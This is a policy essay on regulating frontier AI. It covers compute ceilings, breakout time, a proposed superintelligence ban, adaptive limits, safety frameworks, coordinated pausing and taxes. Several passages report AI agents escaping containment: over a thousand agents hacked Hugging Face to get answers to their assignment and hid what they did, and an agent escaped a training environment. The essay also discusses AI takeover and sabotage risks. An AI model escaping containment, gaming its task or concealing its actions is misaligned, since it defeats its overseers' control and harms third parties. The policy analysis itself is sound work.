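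Countries have agreed before to limits below what they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Those governments knew what a battleship could do, though, whereas AI negotiators would be giving up models of a kind already in use to guard against a model nobody has seen.

### Breakout time

A cap on computing power should be low enough that others can notice a violation and intervene before it leads to a dangerous system. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran applied the same principle. It aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that others would have time to respond if it broke the rules. In arms control, this interval is called the breakout time. For AI, it is the time a skilled and well-equipped team would need to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones.

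A ceiling just below the dangerous level gives almost no protection against cheating. Because AI systems help to build their successors, progress may be fastest just before that level. Suppose dangerous capability begins at 100 on some scale, and a team could get from 60 to 80 in two years and from 80 to 100 in one. If the team broke the limit, a ceiling at 80 would leave one year to respond, and a ceiling at 60 would leave three. A model at 80 may be harmless, but allowing it would give up two years of warning.

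A September 2026 proposal applies this reasoning to AI, with a target breakout time of two to three years. The estimates are so uncertain that three years might turn out to be one, which would still give slow institutions some time to act. With a one-year target, the same error would leave four months. The ceiling might therefore have to be below the strongest existing models, in which case their owners would have to delete the weights.

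Limiting the number of chips also lengthens the breakout time, so a stricter limit on chips could compensate for a higher ceiling. In the treaty draft, the limit on chips matters more than the training threshold. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, and they calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take less than twelve days. They acknowledge that a country that openly broke the agreement might move quickly with the chips it had. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more, but people would also lose today's AI.

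Breakout time is a defence against rule-breakers, so the case for it rests on rivalry and would hold even if every developer judged the risks perfectly. It also doesn't give a fixed ceiling. If somebody publishes a better training method, a rule-breaker could get from permitted to dangerous systems sooner, and the ceiling has to come down to preserve the same two or three years of warning.

### Banning capabilities instead

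The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, would prohibit the capabilities themselves. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is much broader than the treaty draft's definition and would cover what most people call AGI.

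The precursor traits widen the ban further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and a system with just one of the six listed would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that penalties would run to 20 years in prison in some cases.

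Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies are already using. This is a fair reading, since the sponsors' own press release described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, but the treaty draft also sets its limit below existing models. The more serious difficulty is that a company may discover a forbidden trait only once the model exists, when it already possesses an illegal system. This problem led the MIRI team to count FLOP instead. Since the bill's criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, a careful company would have to stop well short of any listed trait and guess where that point is.

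The bill's sponsors base their case on the technology's danger, citing the developers' own statements. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that the leaders of the major companies publicly acknowledge that the technology "is escaping their control." The announcement also cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing. Some of the bill's supporters work at the leading companies. Cappelletti quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who thinks that superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." The researcher, who may know more about the gamble than any regulator, objects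 to taking it at all.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the current bill uses that term once and never defines it.

### Carlsmith on restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for slowing down, arguing that making AI safe takes time and that developers may at some stage need more of it than a race allows. In his view, people who accept that this could happen but reject any restraint are in effect planning for humanity to die if it does. He therefore wants governments to prepare now so that they can slow AI development if the evidence gets worse.

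Carlsmith argues that a country may do better by holding back if its rival does too, contrary to the common objection that racing is better whatever the rival does. In his example, a country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, it makes sense to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and getting superintelligence first may not be worth that.

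Whether a country should rush depends on how much it values leading. Let a world it leads be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world led by its rival v. Carlsmith supposes that if neither country rushes, the outcome is worth something between 1 and v, say the midpoint, (1 + v)/2. When the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Waiting is therefore better if v is above about 0.11, meaning the country thinks a rival-led world would be more than about a ninth as good as one it leads. Mutual racing and mutual waiting are then both stable, and an agreement only has to move the two countries from racing to waiting and assure each that the other is complying.

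Optimism can remove the reason to wait. Suppose the country puts the risk at only 2% if it rushes and 1% if neither side does. Waiting is then better only if v is above 0.98, which means the country hardly minds who wins. Carlsmith acknowledges that a player who doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever others do, and may not want an agreement. A treaty based on fear of the danger therefore works only among countries that share that fear. The others would have to be persuaded or compelled, even if they were entirely open about their optimism.

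Carlsmith thinks restraint can go too far, because delay prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and postpones whatever safe AI could do about them. On Carlsmith's rough figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Achieving that reduction should be easy at first but may become hard later. Carlsmith therefore warns against requiring something like formal proof or near-total consensus before development can resume, and would prefer a regime that reweighs the benefits and harms at each new level. The treaty draft is hard to reconcile with this view, because it could keep its ceiling in place for decades until there is an established consensus.

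Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of keeping a ceiling in place for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but does not expect it to last for decades. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they would struggle to find a secret group of researchers working on better algorithms, and surveillance thorough enough to do so would be frightening in itself. Restraint could also concentrate power or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states.

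An international ceiling on computing power could be as hard to lift as to maintain. A government can impose a ceiling based on public evidence, but the evidence for raising it would come largely from developers' private knowledge. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that keeps its secrets. An international body would include staff from rival countries, and Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed them would soon reach China, where it might help a secret project. The countries could share their secrets freely, but the leading country would give up its advantage. They could also halt development without a procedure for resuming it, which Carlsmith considers a significant flaw. Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI-assisted verification might one day allow inspectors to check a safety case without learning how the system works.

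## The case for a limit that moves with evidence

A regulator can also learn, by testing new models itself, collecting accident reports or paying outside researchers to look for dangers, but a limit fixed at the start does not change with what it finds. A safe project stays blocked even after the evidence improves, and a dangerous one may continue up to the old level after the evidence worsens. In their general model, Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the limit move with the regulator's own evidence, while development below it stays unrestricted and untaxed.

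*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules that change with new information as the default for any emerging technology, because regulators know little at the start and the technology keeps changing. It also warns that companies may respond to a rule by getting around it, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave out of their model.

### Whose evidence counts

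In the worked example, the regulator starts out 90% sure that the technology is safe and sets the limit at 0.73. If its own tests go well and its confidence rises to 95%, the odds of safety become 19 to 1 and its preferred limit rises to ln(19)/3, or 0.98. If the tests go badly and its confidence falls to 70%, its preferred limit falls to 0.28. A developer that has already passed 0.28 cannot go back, so it has to stop at once.

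The developer's stated confidence does not affect the limit, since any developer would claim to be sure. A company's test results can move the limit if inspectors can repeat the test or watch the company run it, because the results then become the regulator's own evidence. A summary of a test that nobody else can check leaves the regulator relying on the company's word.

A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute took a similar view in a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The coalition asked that the government rather than companies set binding safety standards, and that independent auditors examine the models.

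The moving limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The proof follows the same steps as the one for the fixed ceiling, except that the guarantee is now what society would get if the regulator controlled development directly and responded to its own evidence.

The size of the improvement depends on how much the regulator learns. Suppose its test results arrive when the developer is at level 0.5, and they have a 0.8 chance of raising the regulator's confidence to 95% and a 0.2 chance of lowering it to 70%. Society's expected loss is 0.60 with a fixed ceiling at 0.73. The expected loss falls to 0.54 with a limit that moves to 0.98 after good results and halts the developer at 0.5 after bad ones.

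A regulator would choose these levels if it expected to learn nothing more, but the full rule also accounts for what it expects to learn. Suppose a test could settle whether the technology is safe, but only once development reaches level 1. If the regulator allows development to reach that level, there is a 10% chance that the test shows the technology is harmful, in which case development ends there with a loss of about 4.5. Otherwise the technology is safe, development can continue, and the loss almost disappears. The expected loss is 0.45, compared with 0.60 for stopping at 0.73, so the regulator should set the limit at 1 until it has the result. The test would be worth reaching at any level up to about 1.19, above which the risk of harm from reaching it would be too great.

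### Why the regulator should not pay for progress

Other rules match the moving limit's guarantee, which is the best possible. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that all such rules share the same hard limit, and that below it they must never charge a developer more for continuing to the limit than for stopping sooner. Many odd schedules meet this condition, including some that tax one stretch of development and reward the next. A regulator that excludes these alternating schedules can either leave development below the limit untaxed or pay developers to approach it.

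Subsidizing developers to reach the limit is a mistake because it weakens their response to bad news. Suppose the developer in the example gets troubling results, and its confidence has fallen to 60% by level 0.41. Without a subsidy, it stops there, and the regulator's expected loss, given what the developer knows, is 1.06. A subsidy worth only 0.013 on the developer's payoff scale would make it continue to 0.73, raising that expected loss to 1.40.

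Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem generalizes this. Whatever the developer learns or wants, free development up to the limit serves society at least as well as any subsidy with the same guarantee, and in some cases better. For schedules that alternate, the theorem shows only that none of them beats the free rule for every kind of developer. An alternating schedule might still do better against a particular kind, but the regulator would have to know it faced that kind.

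### Why the regulator has no reason to change its mind

People who announce a strict rule are often tempted to break it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention banks and monopolies as areas where regulators face this temptation. A company that expects the regulator to give way will behave differently from the start. A good rule should therefore be time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it, whatever has happened since.

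A developer might stop well below the limit in the hope of better terms to continue, but when development is free, the regulator would not want to restart the project. Whatever made the developer stop would have made the regulator stop too, and probably sooner. If the developer is still building, the regulator can infer little more than that it hasn't found proof of harm, which is too little to justify a new rule. A developer that reaches the limit and asks to continue may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator leaves the limit at the level its own evidence supports.

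Subsidies fail this test because, once a developer was halfway to the limit, the regulator would want to cancel the remaining payments so that a developer with bad news would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of possible levels is finite, the free rule with a moving limit is the only time-consistent rule among those with the best guarantee. A regulator that learns would also be tempted to move a fixed limit. The developer knows that, at 95% confidence, the regulator would prefer a limit of 0.98 to one of 0.73.

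Time consistency means that a regulator whose aims stay the same has no reason to alter the rule. The regulator may still alter it if those aims change, because it has come to care more about the companies' success or has a new government to please.

### When waiting also teaches

In this first model, the regulator learns only as development advances. But some dangers take time to appear. A drug may have a side effect that shows up only after several years, no matter how many people take it in the first year. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator learn both as development advances and as time passes. Each year, the developer chooses a level, which it can raise but never lower, and society gains or suffers from the technology at that level until the next choice.

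The prospect of learning by waiting lowers today's limit. Take the same regulator over two years, and suppose that the truth will come out at the end of the first year at whatever level development has reached. If the technology is safe, the developer can go as high as it likes in the second year. If it is harmful, society is stuck with the first year's level and suffers the damage twice. Counting both years equally, the part of the expected loss that depends on the first year's level l is

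0.9 × e^(−1.5l) + 0.2 × e^(1.5l).

The best limit for the first year is 0.50, whereas a regulator that expected to learn nothing would choose 0.73 for both years. The first year's limit falls to 0.20 if the damage would last for five years, and to zero if it would last for nine, in which case the regulator should allow nothing until it knows more.

In practice the truth is more likely to emerge gradually. Suppose that each year, half of the harmful technologies that have so far looked fine show a visible symptom. A year without a symptom doubles the odds of safety, and the level the regulator prefers on its current belief rises by ln(2)/3, or 0.23, from 0.73 to 0.96 and then to 1.19. The full rule starts lower, for the reason just given, and catches up by the final year. Under both rules, the cap rises a little after each year without a symptom and development stops where it is if one appears,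 so learning by waiting leads to a speed limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo again prove, for a finite number of levels, that such a cap has the best worst-case guarantee and is the only time-consistent rule with that guarantee. The new part of the proof deals with a developer that goes more slowly than the cap allows. The developer may be holding back in case bad news arrives next year, when it could no longer undo what it had built. The regulator, being more cautious, would value this flexibility at least as much as the developer does.

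The rule sets a maximum level for each date but doesn't restrict how far a developer may jump to reach it, so the word "speed" can mislead. A company that stayed at 0.2 for two years could go straight to 1.19 in the third. In the model, the jump itself is harmless because damage depends only on the level. If sudden jumps in AI were dangerous in themselves, the regulator would also need a rule like the one that lets a company's training compute at most double each year.

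Waiting can also make a technology safer, for example by giving researchers time to find a remedy or legislators time to pass a law. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, which is slower at higher levels because large-scale harms are harder to fix. A speed limit is still the best rule by their standard, but the regulator now has a second reason to wait, and the cap can loosen over time even if no new evidence arrives.

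### Drug trials and financial sandboxes

Medicine has the best-established version of an adjustable limit. Since the 1960s, American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe enough to test on people, and they now test it in phases, each with more patients than the last. The company can stop during a phase, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to let it start the next. Financial sandboxes work similarly. In Britain, a firm tests its product for six months and then applies for permission to sell it more widely. Almost every country with a sandbox has also excluded some kinds of product.

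Drug regulators have an advantage over AI regulators because placebo-controlled trials show them whether a drug works. As long as the company reports its trials honestly, the regulator knows almost as much as the company does, so it loses little by ignoring the company's opinion. Koh and Sanguanmoo class AI as an opaque technology, meaning that nobody can be sure what the next model will teach us about later ones. An AI regulator may learn very little unless it pays for its own research. If it learns nothing, an adjustable limit works the same way as a fixed one. The EU unit of 36 evaluators would have to produce a good deal of evidence to make an adjustable limit worth choosing over a fixed one.

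Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Allen's ten-year review on another problem with financial sandboxes, which is that regulators became "cheerleaders and sponsors" of the innovations they had selected. According to Allen, this helped harmful products such as predatory loans to spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret official sponsorship as a subsidy below the limit, which would make firms less willing to stop when they learn something bad. They also cite an estimate that firms in the British sandbox raised 15% more capital. This fits their interpretation, but investors may instead have valued the chance to see a product tested.

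Sponsorship may do more damage than the theory accounts for. A subsidy distorts only the firm's decision to stop, but a regulator that has publicly backed a firm also has a reason to interpret the firm's results favorably. The theory depends on the regulator reading its own evidence correctly.

### Proposals for AI

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* applies the idea of trial phases to AI. Each 1 January, the regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run. It would evaluate all models submitted by 30 June together and approve the safe ones on 31 December, so a company would gain nothing by finishing its model in a month. Safety researchers would then have a year to study the approved models and design new tests. If no model passed, the regulator would delay the next increase. The plan depends on tests designed for one generation of models working well on the next. If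 danger can appear abruptly, a year of good results at one size is weaker evidence about the next size than the schedule requires.

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. In response, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States alone. The group, which forecasts AI development, would start with the simplest option, then choose one of the middle two, and work towards the last.

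| Option | Suggested rule | How it adjusts | A weakness the group admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | The government ends the pause when a better rule is ready | Companies can stockpile training data and make their models cheaper to run |
| Quotas for computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | The government changes the shares as it measures capability | Most of the time gained comes at low capability, where it is worth least |
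| Age limit | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | The permitted models improve as newer ones age | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company must keep existential risk below 1% a month | Outside assessors update their estimates | Companies will press the assessors to call their models safe |

The quotas show how a regulator can avoid relying on a developer's word. Safety research and research into stronger models overlap so much that an inspector would struggle to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of the work they count towards the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to build stronger models would pay the whole cost of work that benefited its rivals.

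The group thinks the risk limit would be best if governments could make it work. Assessors with the same access as employees would close much of the gap between what the company and the regulator know. Under the risk limit, a company could also develop AI faster by making its models safer, which quotas would not allow.

The 1% figure comes from a rough calculation. The AI Futures Project assumes that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75%, and thinks regulation might cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a total risk of 40% in about 17 months. But the rule is meant to slow development, and if the period lasted 30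 months, the total would be about 60%. A limit on the hazard, the risk in any one month, therefore does not limit the total risk, and it would have to become stricter the longer the dangerous period lasted.

US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would allow CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use, so the regulator would have its own evidence. The parts of the draft quoted in the report give no figure for the bounds. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available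 almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promotes the emergency powers but does not mention the power to limit growth.

OpenAI has also called for adjustable limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that keeping people in control is a reason both to go on building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want the limits to evolve, and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people could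 still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But a developer can meet any burden of proof if it also judges the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule also requires a limit that can be lowered, but OpenAI's plan, as Constantin describes it, only provides for raising it.

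### Will a limit that can rise always rise?

The main objection to adjustable limits is that companies will push them up regardless of the evidence. An AI company has far more to gain from a higher limit than any member of the public has to lose, and it knows more than the officials it has to persuade. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. It adds that a badly run system of risk assessments might displace cruder rules that are harder to game.

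Developers have already tried to shape the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is today. This is a critic's assessment of a draft, but Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, and other developers are unlikely to lobby less.

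Developers' own commitments to hold back are another test of the objection, because the company that has to stop also decides when the rule changes. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a developer does sometimes stop after bad news. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume, and it now argues for shared rules because it fears that cautious companies will otherwise fall behind.

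Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more capable, reached version 3 in 2026. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite that version as an example of a developer wanting to buy time for safety work. A policy that follows the evidence has to change, so revision alone doesn't show that a company has given in to pressure. The test is whether any loosening followed new evidence of safety or only new competition. Outsiders can seldom tell which, and the signatories of the ARI letter complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into whether companies follow their own commitments.

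Modest pressure on the regulator could cancel the benefit of an adjustable limit. In the earlier example, test results arrived at level 0.5 and a moving limit cut the expected loss from 0.60 to 0.54. Suppose lobbying leads the regulator to overstate the odds of safety by a factor of 2.7, so that it treats 95% confidence as 98% and 70% as 86%. It then raises the limit too far after good results and lets the developer continue after bad ones. The expected loss returns to 0.60, and any stronger bias makes the adjustable limit worse than the fixed one. This comparison slightly favors the fixed ceiling because it assumes the regulator was under no pressure when setting it.

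One remedy is to let the regulator lower the limit but not raise it. In this example, that would preserve a little more than half of the benefit, because much of the value of learning comes from being able to stop. If the tests instead revealed the truth with certainty, a limit that could only fall would preserve less than a quarter, because it would hold back the technology even when everyone knew it was safe. A government could also allow increases but have a different body approve them from the one that supervises the companies day to day, or publish in advance which test results would justify them.

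A regulator can also face pressure to withhold approval. A reader of *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* objects that a regulator able to block the next increase would do so indefinitely as AI approached superintelligence, because every model would by then be at least somewhat dangerous. Critics similarly complain that drug regulators approve useful medicines too slowly. The plan addresses this objection by holding the regulator to a fixed timetable and deregulating models two or three generations old. That prevents permanent bans on models of a size already approved, but if no larger model ever passes, the limit stays where it is.

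## The case for graduated duties, taxes and liability

Any limit, fixed or adjustable, holds back companies that are right to be 99% confident their projects are safe along with those that are wrong, because the regulator can't tell them apart. Supporters of graduated duties, taxes and liability would let them all continue, on terms that get stricter as the danger grows. A company with a safe project could meet those terms, while one with a risky project would have to decide whether it was still worth continuing.

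### Duties that grow with capability

AI companies have already written rules of this kind for themselves. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which pair capability levels with safeguards. OpenAI, for example, set a threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches it if an advance comparable to the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and the company can sustain that pace for several months. A model past a threshold needs stronger protection against theft, misuse or loss of control. A good framework commits the company to stop until it can provide that protection.

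A duty works like a charge as long as a company can meet it, because it makes the next level more expensive. If nobody knows how to meet it, it works like a ceiling based on what the model can do rather than how much computing power went into it. Such a duty could let a harmless large model go ahead while stopping a dangerous small one, which no limit set in FLOP can do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. On that criterion, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, the mark for a structured approach with important gaps. Five companies scored 25%, Google DeepMind and Naver 10%, and Cohere zero.

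All four leading developers left themselves room to continue developing or deploying their models. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, but has since replaced that version of its policy with one that drops the unilateral commitment. Meta would stop only if its model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

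The safeguards are even harder to check. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. Without such a standard, an inspector can't tell whether the company has done its duty. In most of the frameworks, the company's own executives also make the final decision.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' published commitments rather than their conduct, so a company could score well on promises it ignored, or badly because its document was vague, even if its practices were good. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%. Much of the weakness therefore comes from what companies have chosen to promise. A law could require a halting clause and put someone other than the company in charge of applying it,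 so the low scores count against voluntary frameworks more than against graduated duties.

### Pausing together

A company that halts alone may lose ground to rivals that are heading towards the same danger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that one developer's failed test should stop the others too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to design biological weapons.
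2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and deployment of similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure from the company, from a public announcement or from an auditor they share. They then pause their own similar work.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
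5. Developers resume the paused work only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between developers, contracts with a single auditor, or law. Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement because it restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. Alaga and Schuett suggest that having a third party pass on the news could avoid some of this difficulty. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme does not define which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous or which models count as similar.

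Under coordinated pausing, every company would learn of one company's bad news, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's race model assumes. But the scheme does nothing until a test finds a problem. If warnings come late under bad-news learning, developers would pass test after test, grow more confident and continue, just as they would without the scheme.

Developers might also avoid investigating dangerous properties if finding them would trigger regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A shared pause makes this less tempting, since the company that reports a problem doesn't fall behind the others. It would still lose revenue, and a company well ahead of its competitors would have more to lose than one behind them.

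### Approval before release

Governments could require approval before companies release advanced AI, rather than let the companies decide. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal evaluation programme that developers of advanced AI would have to go through before their systems entered interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is not law, would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

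Under such a law, a company that satisfied the regulator could release a model of any capability, so a developer with good evidence would not have to wait for a general limit to rise. The approval process would also give the regulator its own evidence. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) favours independent monitors inside the companies, who could see more than an official reading an application.

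Approval at release can come too late, because by then the developer may have used the model internally for months, and a thief could copy it. It is early enough for dangers that appear only when the public gets access, such as misuse by customers. But if a model might escape or sabotage its developer's work, approval would have to come before training, or at least before internal use.

### Regulating the whole company

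Many duties apply to a model, usually because of how much compute was used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the model is the wrong target. They would have the rules cover a developer once it spent, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and have regulators oversee its activities as a whole.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a 2024 California bill. Its strength came partly from computing done while it answered a question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee has sabotaged its safety monitoring. Two models that are harmless alone could also be dangerous together, for example if one is good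 at planning and the other can supply unpublished facts about pathogens.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank changes how it operates, so regulators supervise the bank. A frontier developer keeps altering its models and the systems around them, which makes it more like a bank.

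The FRONTIER Act would set requirements that vary with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the revised bill would set no binding federal safety standards.

A spending threshold would exempt start-ups and concentrate scarce inspectors on the five to ten American companies at the frontier, but it would miss a low-budget project that used somebody else's discoveries to build a dangerous system. A government would also still have to decide what to require of the companies it regulates. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that their approach is compatible with strict or lenient requirements, so a government could supervise whole companies and still impose a ceiling on each. Supervision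 would also help it set the ceiling, because officials who know how a company works can better judge its evidence.

### What a price does better than a limit

A duty specifies what a company must do, whereas a price instrument changes what each option costs and leaves the choice to the company. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman compared a fixed tax with a fixed quantity when the regulator is unsure of the costs and benefits. According to Kang's (2026) summary in *Prices vs. Quantities*, which works better depends on the relative slopes of the marginal cost and marginal benefit curves.

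Suppose, with invented numbers, that a little more development at level l is worth a − l to a company. The regulator expects a to be 10, but the true value will be 8 or 12. The regulator must commit to a limit or a tax before learning a, and it sets either one so that the company would stop at level 5 if a were 10.

Suppose the harm from a little more development rises with the level three times as fast as its value falls. The best stopping levels are then 4.5 and 5.5, so the limit misses by half a level. Under the tax, the company goes to 3 or 7 and misses by one and a half. If the harm rises only a third as fast as the value falls, the best levels are 3.5 and 6.5, so the tax misses by half a level and the limit by one and a half. A limit is safer when a small excess does great damage, and a tax is better when misjudging what development is worth would have serious consequences.

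The blogger felipecalerof concludes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that sudden dangers such as a loss of control call for caps, and gradual ones such as unemployment call for taxes. That seems right if the regulator knows roughly where the sudden danger lies. But if a catastrophe is equally likely to begin at any of the next five steps, each step adds the same expected harm when seen from the start, even though the harm would be abrupt. Weitzman's rule then favours a tax.

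However, his comparison assumes that the company has private knowledge only about its own gains, and this assumption fits AI badly. An AI company may also know something about the danger, and a tax leads it to act on that knowledge only to the extent that it would suffer the harm itself.

### A tax in the worked example

In the earlier example, each party's payoff from a technology worth W is −exp(−cW), where c is 0.5 for the developer and 1.5 for the regulator. Suppose the regulator subtracts a tax of 0.02 from the developer's payoff for each level the developer reaches.

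If the developer is certain that the technology is safe, a little more development adds 0.5 × e^(−0.5l) per level to its payoff. This falls to 0.02 when l is 2 × ln(25), or about 6.4, so the developer stops there. Even a small tax therefore limits how far this developer goes. The limit is much too high for a regulator that would stop at 0.73, but a higher tax can lower it.

A tax of 0.24 per level makes the same developer stop at 0.73, the level the regulator wants, if it is 90% confident and learns nothing. If it becomes certain of safety, it continues to 1.47, so the tax, unlike a ceiling, lets a developer go further when its confidence is justified.

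| The developer | What it learns | Ceiling at 0.73 | Tax of 0.24 per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| c = 0.5 | The truth, before it starts | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| c = 0.5 | Bad news, timed in the worst way | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Risk-neutral | Nothing | 0.60 | 181 |

*The regulator's expected loss, leaving out the tax revenue, if development can reach level 5.*

If the developer is the kind the regulator had in mind, the tax is attractive. It halves the expected loss if the developer learns the truth in time, and raises it by only 0.02 if warnings come at the worst moments. In the last row, the regulator has misjudged the developer, which is risk-neutral and has payoff W. When this developer is 90% confident, it expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per level, so it pays the 0.24 tax and continues to the end.

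The lower tax hardly restrains such a developer. At 51% confidence, it gains 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 per level, exactly the amount of the tax. It is then indifferent, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that an indifferent developer continues. At any higher confidence, it goes to the end because it still gains after paying the tax. So a tax that would stop one developer despite complete certainty fails to stop another that is barely more than 50% confident in the technology. The regulator has to know what the developer stands to gain and how it feels about risk to set the right tax, but not to enforce a ceiling.

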